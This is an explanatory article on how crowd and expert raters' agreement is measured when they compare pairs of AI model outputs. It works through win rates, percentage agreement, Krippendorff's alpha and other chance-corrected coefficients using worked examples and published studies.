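# Agreement among crowd raters who compare AI outputs, and its effect on win rates

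## How raters compare two outputs and how a win rate is computed

Human evaluation of AI models often uses pairwise comparisons. Two models receive the same prompt, and a person reads both outputs without knowing which model produced which, then picks the better one. Repeating this over a few hundred prompts gives a win rate, the share of comparisons that one model wins against the other. Companies quote win rates when they release a model, and public leaderboards use the same kind of judgement to rank dozens of models.

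Raters often disagree, sometimes because one of them skims or misreads the instructions, and sometimes because one wants a short answer and another wants a thorough one. Errors obscure what raters actually prefer, but differences in taste are part of what the evaluation is meant to measure. The level of agreement alone therefore doesn't show whether a win rate is correct.

### From prompt to vote

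Cohere's *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a language model for business use, describes a fairly ordinary in-house method of collecting prompts. Cohere's raters wrote most of the prompts from scratch, since prompts from an existing collection might already be in a competitor's training data. Cohere asked for complex prompts and measured complexity by the number of separate demands, so a request for a summary scores one and a request for a summary of a certain length scores two. Another of Cohere's models then filtered the prompts, leaving about 800, of which 350 were general, 150 called for reasoning or mathematics and 300 were about code.

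The alternative is to let raters ask whatever they like. Chatbot Arena (now Arena) is the best-known site that works this way. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models that the site has picked, and votes. Cohere did not rely on it to choose between candidate models because a new model often needs several thousand ratings before its score settles, and because visitors' prompts tend towards simpler topics.

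An item is a prompt and its two outputs, and a vote is one rater's judgement of one item. The organisers hide the models' identities before voting starts. For the human evaluation in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), the team labelled the outputs A and B and kept the list of which was which in a private file until the rating was over. Public sites usually show the models' names right after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards its rankings.

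Blinding is imperfect because models have recognisable habits. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) removed model names from the files in *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks from 44 occupations, but left style and content unchanged. They concede that some graders may have guessed the source, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude frequently wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

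Because some raters lean towards whichever output they see first, Cohere shuffled the two outputs at random. Shuffling does not remove this bias, but it puts each model's output first about half the time, so the bias adds noise without systematically helping either model.

Then there is the question of what the rater can answer. The simplest version is a forced choice, A or B. Many designs add a tie, and Chatbot Arena has a fourth button for "both are bad". Others ask how strong the preference is. Cohere offered five options, from "Completion A is much better" through a tie to "Completion B is much better", and had raters score each output separately from 1 to 5 before they compared the two. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset that NVIDIA built for training models, used six grades of preference and no tie, though raters could declare neither response valid.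 (The average over 40,476 items was −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3, so these raters had little overall lean towards the first or the second response.)

How often raters call a tie depends heavily on the question. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had people talk to two models at once and then compare them on several qualities. Participants called a tie 10% of the time when asked for an overall winner, but 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, possibly because most of the conversations didn't test either model's ethics.

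### Who the raters are

Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where anyone could post small paid tasks, was for years a common source of inexpensive raters. It shut permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026). Published results based on its workers' ratings still circulate, but nobody can repeat those studies with the same pool of workers.

Prolific, another platform that recruits people for paid online studies, supplies similar raters. Petrova and colleagues, who work for Prolific, recruited 23,404 participants there at £9 an hour, spread over 22 demographic groups in the US and the UK. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025) used 428 raters, chosen more selectively and paid $16 an hour. All were native English speakers in the United States who had at least a bachelor's degree and had completed more than 1,000 earlier tasks with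 an approval rate above 90%. Both groups count as "crowdworkers", so the word alone gives little information about who did the judging.

Larger companies often hire contractors through vendors. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part in Wang and colleagues' work. The vendor Scale AI managed the raters for general, scientific and coding prompts, and Translated managed those for prompts in other languages. Raters needed a relevant degree for science prompts and work experience in software engineering for coding prompts. Scale AI's raters mostly gave clear preferences, whereas Translated's clustered around the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may have trained its raters, explicitly or not, to give stronger judgements, but they also note that the multilingual prompts may have been easier and the responses closer in quality.

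Volunteers are the cheapest pool and by far the largest. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) report in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* that Chatbot Arena's public log holds about 1.8 million blind votes from May 2023 to mid-August 2024. Smaller sites copy the format. *RSI Arena* (2026) collected 1,685 ordinary votes over four days, online and at a conference in San Francisco. Volunteers ask questions they want answered, but because they choose to take part, there is no particular reason to expect them to resemble a model's eventual users.

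Other studies use domain experts as raters. Patwardhan and colleagues recruited professionals with an average of 14 years of experience, and a single comparison took over an hour. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an Arena-style site for questions about the scientific literature. The site began with 102 researchers and has collected 20,832 votes.

### One vote per item, or several

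The number of people who judge the same item matters more for measuring agreement than the pool the raters come from.

On Arena and similar sites, normally only one person judges each item. A visitor writes a prompt, sees two new answers and votes. In the conversations that Petrova and colleagues collected, too, the only judge is the person who held the conversation. Agreement can't be calculated directly unless at least two people vote on the same item, however many votes come in overall. Zhao and colleagues therefore ran a separate check in which a second expert judged items that someone had already voted on.

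Other studies collect several votes per item from the start. In *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, three raters judged each item and the majority decided. Patwardhan and colleagues took three outputs from each model for each task and had three experts grade each output, for nine comparisons per task and model. They could therefore report that their experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. In MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 items, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every item, so researchers can compare the two pools as well as individual raters. *Whose Gold?* (2026), which analyses MultiPref, notes that few preference datasets keep each rater's own label.

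Teams often filter the votes before releasing or analysing them. Wang and colleagues collected three to five votes per item, kept the three that agreed most with each other, and dropped the item if even those three disagreed widely. This is a sensible way to make clean training data, but agreement among the remaining votes will look higher than agreement among all the original votes.

### From votes to a win rate

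Cohere computes the win rate with the usual formula, in which a tie counts as half a win:

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{\text{wins} + 0.5 \times \text{ties}}{\text{wins} + \text{ties} + \text{losses}}$$

A win rate of 50% means raters preferred the two models equally often. "Much better" and "slightly better" both count as one win. Cohere found that using the full five-point scale in the calculation did not change the models' ranking. It kept the finer options because they help raters feel confident in their choices.

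On general prompts, Command A scored 50.4% against OpenAI's GPT-4o and 68.8% against Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. On reasoning prompts, it scored 30.7% against GPT-4.5 Preview. The GPT-4o result is nearly a draw. Cohere does not give the number of votes per item, but if each of the 350 general prompts received one vote, 50.4% is about 176.5 points out of 350, where 175 would be a draw. Changing one vote from a win to a loss would lower the score by 0.3 percentage points and eliminate most of the lead. A few changed votes are much less likely to affect the outcome of a large defeat such as the 30.7% result.

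On average, 65 raters contributed to each run of 800 samples, or about 12 votes per rater assuming one vote per sample. Cohere doesn't report agreement among these raters, so readers can't tell directly whether another 65 raters would have voted similarly.

Counting a tie as half a win is only one convention. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* leaves ties out of the win rate and reports them separately. Patwardhan and colleagues count ties as full wins in their headline figure, in which experts judged 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's outputs to be better than or as good as a human professional's. That 47.6% is not directly comparable to Cohere's 50.4% because the two figures treat ties differently.

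### A ten-item example

A small invented dataset makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Three raters compare models X and Y on ten items, with no ties allowed.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for X | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Votes for Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

X receives 19 of the 30 votes, so its win rate is 19/30, or 63.3%. Because this calculation uses every individual vote, the result is a vote share. (Giving each item to the model that most raters chose, and only then counting, would produce a majority win rate, which can differ.)

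The 63.3% alone doesn't show how far it can be trusted, because raters who agree much more often can produce the same figure. In the table above, the three raters are unanimous on only four of the ten items. Suppose instead that all three had chosen X on six items and Y on three, and that on the last item one had chosen X and two had chosen Y. They would then be unanimous on nine items, but X would still have 19 of the 30 votes.

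Collecting only one vote per item would have hidden the splits. If one of the three raters were picked at random for each item, X would always win items 1 to 3 and always lose item 10, but the other six could go either way. The win rate would still average 63.3% over many such draws, but a single draw could give anything from 30% to 90%.

How much we can trust the win rate depends on several properties of the votes, which are easily confused. One is inter-rater reliability, the extent to which different raters judge the same item the same way. The table gives direct evidence of this because every column has three votes.

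Researchers can measure a rater's consistency over time by giving the same person the same comparison twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 cases. When their first preference was only slight, they preferred the same response in 58.6% of cases (17 of 29). The sample is small, but people who change about a third of their own choices will probably not agree with other raters much more often than they agree with themselves.

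Raters' standards can also drift over months. Chen and colleagues followed votes on pairs of models that never changed and found that the share of "both are bad" verdicts averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share also rose among votes from the same network address, which the voting log uses to identify voters. Among votes that picked a winner, however, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. The extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes that picked a winner, so counting them as ties would move the stronger model's win rate towards 50% even though neither model had changed.

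Validity is how far the judgements measure what the evaluation is meant to measure. Raters can agree perfectly and still give invalid judgements, for instance by all choosing the better-formatted answer when the evaluation is meant to find the more accurate one. To avoid this sort of problem, Zhao and colleagues made every model on their site answer in plain text, without bold type or bullet points.

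## Percentage agreement and what it leaves out

The simplest way to measure inter-rater reliability is to count how often two raters give the same answer. Percentage agreement is the share of pairs of votes on the same item that are the same. If an item has $n$ votes, of which $a$ are for one model, $b$ are for the other and $t$ are ties, its agreement is

$$\frac{a(a-1)+b(b-1)+t(t-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

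and the figure for a dataset is normally the average over its items.

In the ten-item dataset, the three votes on each item form three pairs. All three pairs match on each of the four unanimous items, so each item scores 1. Only one pair matches on each of the six split items, so each scores 1/3. Percentage agreement is the mean of these scores, (4 × 1 + 6 × 1/3) / 10, or 60%. In the variant with nine unanimous items and the same win rate, it is 93.3%.

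Agreement of 60% is not very high, since two people tossing a coin for every item would agree half the time. Agreement on a single item can even fall below 50%. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) includes a comparison, chosen for its difficulty, between two summaries of a Reddit post by a woman anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. One summary misstated her worries, and the other was accurate but missed the gist. Four raters chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one, so only 9 of the 21 pairs of raters agreed, or 43%.

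Average agreement also doesn't show who disagrees with whom. Suppose three raters judge ten items and split two to one on six of them. If the same rater casts the odd vote all six times, the other two agree with each other on every item, and each agrees with the dissenter on only four. If each rater casts the odd vote twice, every pair agrees on six items. The average is 60% in both cases. The organisers need a separate figure for each pair of raters to notice a lone dissenter, who might be careless or might be the only one checking the facts.

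### Agreement with another rater, a researcher or a majority

Many published agreement figures don't compare one ordinary rater with another. Stiennon and colleagues' paper is a useful early example because it reports several kinds of agreement. Its numbers are now mainly of historical interest, since OpenAI's models were writing summaries of fewer than 48 tokens (word fragments).

Raters chose between two summaries and marked their confidence on a nine-point scale, but the agreement figures are based only on which summary they preferred. Most comparisons went to a single rater, though about 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool. Raters agreed with each other 72% of the time in the training data and 73% in the main evaluations.

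On one subset, where both summaries came from the same small model, raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The standard errors are 2 and 4 percentage points, so the raters' higher agreement could easily be chance. OpenAI had also selected for agreement by keeping only raters who passed a threshold for speed and for agreement with the researchers.

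The researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two samples from the same reinforcement-learning model, and about 80% of the time on the easiest, between a weaker model's summary and one written by a person. Where they had discussed the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. The last figure doesn't measure inter-rater reliability in the usual sense, because votes after a discussion are no longer independent. The discussions may have corrected oversights or persuaded people to adopt a colleague's taste.

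Raters who share a standard can still agree poorly with researchers who use a different one. In an earlier project that Stiennon and colleagues built on, raters liked summaries that copied from the source text, and they agreed poorly with the researchers. Agreement between raters and researchers is therefore partly evidence about validity, at least if the evaluation should capture the researchers' judgement.

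Another option is to compare a rater with the majority vote of several others. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which presents a system for simulating human feedback, did this with crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. A rater agreed with the majority of three others 66% of the time. There were no ties, so chance would give 50%.

A short derivation shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Suppose that on every item each rater independently picks the more popular output with probability $p$, with no ties, and let $q = 1-p$. A majority of three raters then picks the more popular output with probability $m = p^3 + 3p^2q$.

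| What is compared | Formula | If p = 75% | If raters toss coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater with another | $1-2pq$ | 62.5% | 50% |
| One rater with the majority of three others | $pm+q(1-m)$ | 67.2% | 50% |
| One rater with a judge who always picks the popular output | $p$ | 75% | 50% |
| One rater with a majority of three that includes the rater's own vote | $1-pq$ | 81.3% | 75% |

All four rows describe the same raters. On these assumptions, Dubois and colleagues' 66% would correspond to about 62% between two individual raters.

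The method in the last row can mislead because each rater's own vote helps decide the majority it is compared with. Even three raters tossing coins would match the majority 75% of the time on average. In the ten-item dataset, 24 of the 30 votes match their item's majority, so this method gives 80%, while pairwise agreement is 60%. *SpeechCritic* (2026), which trains an AI judge of synthetic speech, used three raters per comparison and reports human agreement of 100% on "high-consensus" comparisons and 66.67% on "low-consensus" ones. A 3–0 vote always gives 100% and a 2–1 vote always gives 66.67%, so these figures reflect how the comparisons were sorted and provide no further information about the raters.

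*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) provides a real example of the inflation. In the study, 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six models' answers to the 80 questions in MT-Bench. On the first question of each conversation, two raters agreed 63% of the time, but a rater agreed with the human majority 81% of the time. The majority evidently includes the rater's own vote, because the paper treats the 81% figure as an upper limit on how well any judge could agree with the raters.

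The same arithmetic affects claims that an AI judge agrees with people better than people agree with each other. On MT-Bench, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human raters 85% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of their three pairs matches, but a judge that votes A matches two of the three people. A judge can therefore beat the human figure by consistently siding with the majority. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, gives a similar warning about its own results, which compare AI judges with the average of two experts. Dubois and colleagues' comparison is fairer because they compared both their simulated raters (65%) and the held-out person (66%) with the majority vote of three people.

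Some studies instead show a person someone else's vote and ask whether it is reasonable, which is a much weaker test of agreement. When MT-Bench raters disagreed with GPT-4 and then saw its explanation, they called its judgement reasonable in 75% of cases but were willing to change their own vote in only 34%. Zhao and colleagues checked public votes on their science site this way. Of the 133 votes the reviewers felt able to assess, they called 73.7% clearly reasonable, 17.3% acceptable but debatable and 9.0% wrong. A reviewer who accepts a debatable vote might well have voted the other way, so the first two groups together do not amount to 91% agreement.

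### How ties change the figure

The 63% agreement for MT-Bench counts ties as a third possible answer. If ties are left out, the same raters agree 81% of the time. Part of the difference is due to chance, because two people choosing at random among three equally likely answers match a third of the time, while with two answers they match half the time. A proper correction for chance depends on how often raters use each answer. Stiennon and colleagues excluded every comparison where either person was indifferent, so their 72–73% should be compared with the 81%, not the 63%.

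MT-Bench raters also seem to have agreed poorly about what counts as a tie. The 63% comes from 721 comparisons between raters and the 81% from 479, so at least one rater called a tie in the other 242. The rounded percentages imply that both raters called a tie in only about 66 of these, or 27%. *Whose Gold?* has a similar result for groups of raters. It reports that, on the 2,885 MultiPref items where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, the two groups gave different labels 23.6% of the time but picked opposite winners only 9.2% of the time. Most of the disagreement was between a tie and a preference.

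Leaving out ties also removes many of the hard comparisons. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties in Chatbot Arena's data were most common between closely matched models, with a median tie rate of 21.1% among the closest pairs. The remaining votes come disproportionately from easier comparisons, where raters would probably agree more anyway.

A compromise is to give partial credit. Patwardhan and colleagues score a vote $H$ as 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two experts is then

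$$1-|H_1-H_2|$$

so a tie and a win agree by half. If three experts vote win, win and tie, their agreement is 2/3 by this formula and 1/3 if only exact matches count. Partial credit makes sense, because a tie and a win are closer to each other than a win and a loss. It also raises the chance level: raters who picked the three answers at random, equally often, would score 55.6% (5/9) instead of 33.3%. The 71% agreement among Patwardhan and colleagues' experts is therefore not directly comparable with either of the MT-Bench figures.

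### Easy items and hard items

Suppose the three raters in the ten-item example also compare X with a much weaker model, Z, on ten more items, and all three prefer X every time. Agreement over the twenty items is (6 + 10) / 20, or 80%. That is 20 percentage points higher than before, even though the raters are no more careful and nobody has learned anything new about how X compares with Y.

In two evaluations, raters agreed more when the outputs they compared differed more in quality. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), which studies how people and AI judges assess long research answers, compared six systems, several of them similar in quality. Agreement rose substantially when the analysis kept only three systems, one strong, one middling and one weak. Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts agreed most about the less capable models, whose work was easier to tell apart from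 a professional's. If this pattern holds generally, agreement may fall as models improve, even if the raters don't change.

Automatic judges also agree with people more often when the models or outputs being compared are further apart. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's agreement with human raters rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. *HandWorldBench* (2026), a test of AI-generated video of hands, compared people's preferences with an automatic score for how coherently a video unfolds over time. The two agreed 73.7% of the time when the gap between the two videos' scores was at or below the median, and 88.9% when it was larger. These figures measure agreement between machines and people, but a pair of outputs that is hard for a machine to separate will often be hard for people too.

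Agreement depends on the subject as well as on the models. Zhao and colleagues' second experts came from closely related fields and judged 100 items in each of four disciplines. They agreed with the first expert on 87% of items in healthcare and 78% in the humanities and social sciences. With 100 items per discipline, this gap is suggestive but not conclusive. In *PARIKSHA*, a study of ten Indian languages, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) found that raters agreed less on questions about local culture than on questions about health and finance.

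Recent model evaluations therefore give quite different numbers. Zhao and colleagues' experts agreed 82% of the time on average, and Patwardhan and colleagues' experts 71%. *ReFigBench* (2026), which tests whether models can rebuild scientific figures as editable PowerPoint slides, reports 59.1%, from 154 pairs of outputs that more than one person judged. (With so few pairs, the margin of error is about eight points either way.)

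These figures don't show whether the science experts were the most reliable raters and the slide raters the least, because the tasks are different, Patwardhan and colleagues give half credit for near misses, and nobody knows how the slide raters would have done on the science questions. Even 59.1% might be respectable if most of the slides were close in quality.

Comparisons within one study are safer, provided the items and the scoring stay the same. Zhao and colleagues also asked experts to repeat their own judgements after at least two weeks. The experts matched their earlier votes 94% of the time, while two different experts agreed 82% of the time. If random slips were the only cause of disagreement, the two figures should have been about equal, so a good part of it probably came from steady differences in what the experts knew or what they wanted from an answer.

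## Krippendorff's alpha and other measures that correct for chance

The percentage agreement that guessing would produce depends on how many answers raters can choose from and how often they use each one. A chance-corrected coefficient rescales agreement so that 0 is the level expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Negative values mean that raters agreed less often than expected from chance.

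Several coefficients correct for chance, and they can give noticeably different values for the same votes because they are based on different definitions of chance agreement.

### Calculating alpha

Klaus Krippendorff developed his alpha for content analysis, in which trained readers sort texts into categories. The formula is

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement, the share of vote pairs on the same item that differ. $D_e$ is the expected disagreement, the share that would differ if we drew pairs at random from all the votes, regardless of item.

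In the ten-item dataset, 60% of the pairs match, so $D_o$ is 0.40.

For $D_e$, put all 30 votes in one pool, 19 for X and 11 for Y. A random pair differs if the first vote is for X and the second for Y, or the other way round:

$$D_e=\frac{2\times19\times11}{30\times29}=0.480$$

Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40/0.480, or about 0.17. The raters disagreed only 17% less than random pairs of votes would.

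In the variant where the raters are unanimous on nine items, X still has 19 of the 30 votes, so the expected disagreement is the same. The observed disagreement falls to 0.067 and alpha rises to 0.86, although the win rate is unchanged.

### Other definitions of chance

James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language data, sets out the main alternatives. Most of them have the form

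$$\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected from chance. Observed agreement in the ten-item dataset is 60%, so only the definition of $P_e$ makes a difference.

| Coefficient | How chance agreement arises | Chance agreement | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha | Drawing two different votes from the pool | 52.0% | 0.17 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Drawing a vote, putting it back and drawing again | 53.6% | 0.14 |
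| Bennett's S | Choosing every label equally often | 50.0% | 0.20 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Guessing on some items only, with even odds | 46.4% | 0.25 |

The difference between alpha and Fleiss' kappa is a small-sample correction. With a hundred times as many votes in the same proportions, both would be 0.14.

Kilem Gwet based AC1 on the assumption that raters agree by chance only when they guess. He estimated how often they guess from how evenly they use the labels. With two labels, the estimate is four times the product of their shares, which is 93% here. Half of those guesses would match, so the expected chance agreement is 46.4%. If nearly all votes had the same label, the estimated rate of guessing would be very low.

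Cohen's kappa, probably the best-known coefficient, applies to exactly two raters and uses each rater's own label frequencies. The ten-item table doesn't show who cast which vote, so kappa can't be calculated from it. Suppose two raters agree on 60% of items. If both choose X 70% of the time, chance agreement is 58% and kappa is 0.05. If one chooses X 70% of the time and the other only 30%, chance agreement is 42% and kappa is 0.31. The second pair gets a much higher score for the same agreement because their overall preferences conflict. James writes that alpha equals Cohen's kappa for two raters with no missing votes, but they are only approximately equal, and only if the two raters' label frequencies are similar. Alpha for the second pair would be about 0.20.

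### Missing votes and ordered answers

Alpha suits crowd data mainly because it works with any number of raters, even when some items get more votes than others. Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of votes on every item, which is hard to get when crowdworkers join and leave during a project. Alpha weights each item in proportion to its number of votes and excludes items with a single vote, since they have no pair of votes to compare.

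Suppose the one vote for Y on item 4 went missing. The two remaining votes agree, so five split items are left among 29 votes:

$$D_o=\frac{5\times3\times\frac{2}{3}}{29}=0.345,\qquad D_e=\frac{2\times19\times10}{29\times28}=0.468$$

Alpha is now 0.26. One lost vote has raised it from 0.17, which shows how unstable a coefficient from ten items is.

Alpha can also account for ordered answers such as "slightly better" and "much better". The analyst gives each pair of answers a distance and averages the distances, rather than counting every differing pair as one disagreement. For the distance, the analyst can number the answers from −2 to 2 and square the difference. To calculate Krippendorff's ordinal distance, the analyst counts the votes for all answers that lie between the two, adds half the votes for each of the two answers themselves, and squares the total.

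For example, suppose 100 votes on a five-point scale consist of 10 for "A much better", 30 for "A slightly better", 20 ties, 30 for "B slightly better" and 10 for "B much better". In the table, the smallest distance in each column is 1, since only the ratios between distances affect alpha.

| Pair of votes | Labels without order | Squared difference | Ordinal distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A much better, A slightly better | 1 | 1 | 1 |
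| A slightly better, tie | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| A slightly better, B slightly better | 1 | 4 | 6.3 |
| A much better, B much better | 1 | 16 | 20.3 |

Under either ordered distance, two raters who both prefer A but differ on how strongly disagree only slightly. If the votes are used only to compute a win rate, even that is arguably too strict, since each vote counts as one win. An analyst could instead score a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and square the differences between scores. Any of these choices can be reasonable, but an alpha is hard to interpret unless the paper names the distance.

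### When nearly all the votes are the same

If one label dominates, random pairs of votes rarely differ, so even a few disagreements can lower alpha or kappa sharply. Statisticians call this the prevalence problem.

In *FFE-Hallu* (2026), a test of how models handle Persian idioms and proverbs, two native speakers labelled each output correct, incorrect or hallucinated. They agreed more often on Qwen3-235B's outputs than on GPT-4.1's (94.0% against 91.5%), but Cohen's kappa was much lower for Qwen (0.58 against 0.84). Qwen often invented expressions, which native speakers could easily spot. A kappa of 0.58 with 94.0% agreement implies chance agreement of about 86%, so one label must have been far more common than the others.

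The gap between raw agreement and alpha can be larger still. In *L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), language-teaching practitioners gave pass or fail verdicts on AI-written teaching material. They agreed 89.8% of the time, but alpha was 0.362. If both figures describe the same votes, about 91% of the verdicts had the same label, and two verdicts picked at random would match 84% of the time. Edgell and colleagues take the high raw agreement as a sign that practitioners share an idea of competent work. They may be right, but practitioners who passed almost everything without much thought would also agree often.

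Scores on a scale have the same problem. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two people rated AI-written fact-checks from 0 to 10. Their scores for the coherence of the justifications were within one point of each other 92% of the time, yet alpha was −0.043. The scores covered such a narrow range that the raters had few differences between items to agree on. A low alpha can therefore come from careless raters or from careful raters who judge outputs of nearly equal quality.

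Some researchers also report AC1 for this reason. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), raters scored models on how easy they are to obtain and run. Almost all models received the same score on several questions, so the paper reports an AC1 of 0.95 alongside a kappa of 0.92.

AC1 has the opposite weakness, because it can be high when raters agree only by chance. If two people never read the outputs and each press "pass" on a random 90% of items, they will agree about 82% of the time, and their AC1 will be about 0.78 while their alpha is about 0. An AC1 of 0.78 would be reasonable for two careful raters whose items mostly deserved a pass, but it is absurd for these two. No formula can distinguish the two cases using only the votes, so it seems best to publish percentage agreement and the label frequencies next to any coefficient.

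### Labelling votes by model or by position

Prevalence matters in pairwise comparisons because the analyst can choose what the labels are. In all the calculations on the ten-item dataset so far, each vote's label is the model it favours, X or Y. An analyst could instead label votes by the position of the preferred output, left or right. This choice can change alpha drastically, and papers seldom report it.

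Suppose two raters each pick X on 90% of items, independently of each other and of the item. There are many items and no ties, and the organisers randomly put X on the left half the time, in the same place for both raters. The raters agree when both pick X or both pick Y:

$$0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$$

If the analyst labels votes by model, 90% of the labels are X, so random pairs of labels also agree 82% of the time and differ 18% of the time. Alpha is 1 − 0.18/0.18 = 0.

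If the analyst labels the same votes by position, left and right each get half the votes. Random pairs of votes then differ half the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.18/0.50 = 0.64.

Both values are correct, but they answer different questions:

- Labelling by model tests whether raters agree about which items are exceptions, given how often X wins overall. These two raters don't, because their votes for Y fall on unrelated items.
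- Labelling by position tests whether raters pick the same output more often than people who choose a side blindly. These two clearly do.

Labelling by position is better for checking whether raters paid attention, because raters can't pick X's output 90% of the time without looking at it. Labelling by model is more useful for learning which kinds of prompt suit Y. An alpha of 0 with labels by model doesn't show that X's 90% win rate is noise, because X might be better on every item while each rater makes a mistake 10% of the time.

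The difference is much smaller when the contest is close. Suppose the organisers of the ten-item dataset listed X second on items 1, 4, 5 and 8 and first on the rest. The first and second positions then get 15 votes each, expected disagreement is 2 × 15 × 15/(30 × 29) = 0.517, and alpha is 0.23 instead of 0.17.

Many evaluations shuffle the sides separately for each rater, so two people who both prefer X might click on opposite sides. The analyst therefore has to fix a first and a second output for each item and record every vote by those labels instead of left and right. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) records votes in this way, as +1 for the first of two captioned images and −1 for the second. This is also the natural choice when a dataset compares many models and no single X appears throughout.

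Pooling several questions or match-ups can raise alpha through the same arithmetic. If raters independently pass 90% of outputs on accuracy and 10% on style, alpha is 0 for each question but 0.64 for the two pooled, because half of the pooled labels are passes. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports a pooled Fleiss' kappa of 0.54 and acknowledges that this is higher than the average across separate questions because differences between the questions contribute to the pooled value.

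### Whether 0.80 and 0.667 are sensible thresholds

Researchers often judge alpha by two thresholds from Krippendorff's work on content analysis. At 0.80 or above, they rely on the data. Between 0.667 and 0.80, they draw only tentative conclusions, and below 0.667 they normally discard the data. The thresholds were meant to help researchers decide whether to treat a reader's classifications as facts about the texts. If another trained reader with the same written instructions would have classified many of the texts differently, conclusions based on those classifications would be unreliable. Krippendorff's approach also allows stricter thresholds where mistakes would have serious consequences.

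*Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) uses the thresholds for roughly their original purpose. It compares 46 models' classifications with a reference that human experts settled on, and rates each model as reliable, tentative or unreliable according to its alpha. The thresholds are reasonable here because the task has a written scheme and correct answers.

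In *Autoregressive Mosaics*, Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke (2026) had two people judge 350 pairs of small pictures that language models had drawn by writing code. Alpha was 0.60, which they noted was below the 0.667 threshold. They concluded only that their AI judges matched human preferences much better than chance, but that the two people didn't agree strongly with each other.

For preferences, these are very demanding standards. With two answers, no ties and votes labelled by position, alpha in a large sample is simply

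$$\alpha\approx2P_o-1$$

so an alpha of 0.667 requires 83% agreement and 0.80 requires 90%. If every rater independently picks the more popular output with the same probability $p$, alpha is $(2p-1)^2$, and $p$ has to be about 91% for the lower threshold and 95% for the higher. The OpenAI researchers who compared summaries agreed with each other 73% of the time, which corresponds to an alpha of about 0.46. It would be strange to throw their judgements away.

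Alpha is often too low in ordinary classification work as well. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 published studies in which people had labelled texts. Alpha among people was below 0.4 in seven studies and averaged only 0.61 in the other seven.

Alpha also depends heavily on what raters are asked to judge. In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), three experts rated answers to questions about computer code, and their alpha for the same answers was 0.837 on correctness but 0.324 on clarity. The paper concludes that clarity is inherently harder to judge. That is plausible, but alpha would also be lower if nearly all the answers were about equally clear, because the scores would vary little.

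Researchers don't apply the thresholds consistently, either. *SocialPersona* (2026), a test of personalised AI responses, calls values below 0.67 "tentative", although the usual convention would reject the data. It then describes values of 0.79, 0.71 and 0.65 as moderate to substantial. Others use a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977, which labels anything from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", including the 0.65 that the usual convention would reject. James reviews criticism of fixed thresholds and mentions a proposal to compare a coefficient with the value obtained by repeating the same study.

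The thresholds are easiest to defend when someone needs a trustworthy label for each item, for example to claim that X gave the better answer to a particular prompt. A win rate averages over many items, so random errors on single items matter less. An alpha below 0.667 is still a reason to find out why the raters disagreed, but it is not enough on its own to reject a win rate.

### Published values for comparisons of AI outputs

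Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) report unusually full figures in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* They trained a model to talk to people with dementia and compared its responses with those of other models. Ten raters (six caregivers and four domain experts) cast 1,200 votes on 400 items, three per item. Each label recorded a vote for the new model, the other model or a tie.

Fleiss' kappa, which treated the three answers as unordered, was 0.52. Krippendorff's alpha, which used an ordinal distance that placed a tie between the two preferences, was 0.59. Alpha's small-sample correction is negligible with 1,200 votes, so the difference comes from the ordinal distance. The higher alpha suggests that disagreements were more often between a tie and a preference, and less often between opposite preferences, than expected by chance.

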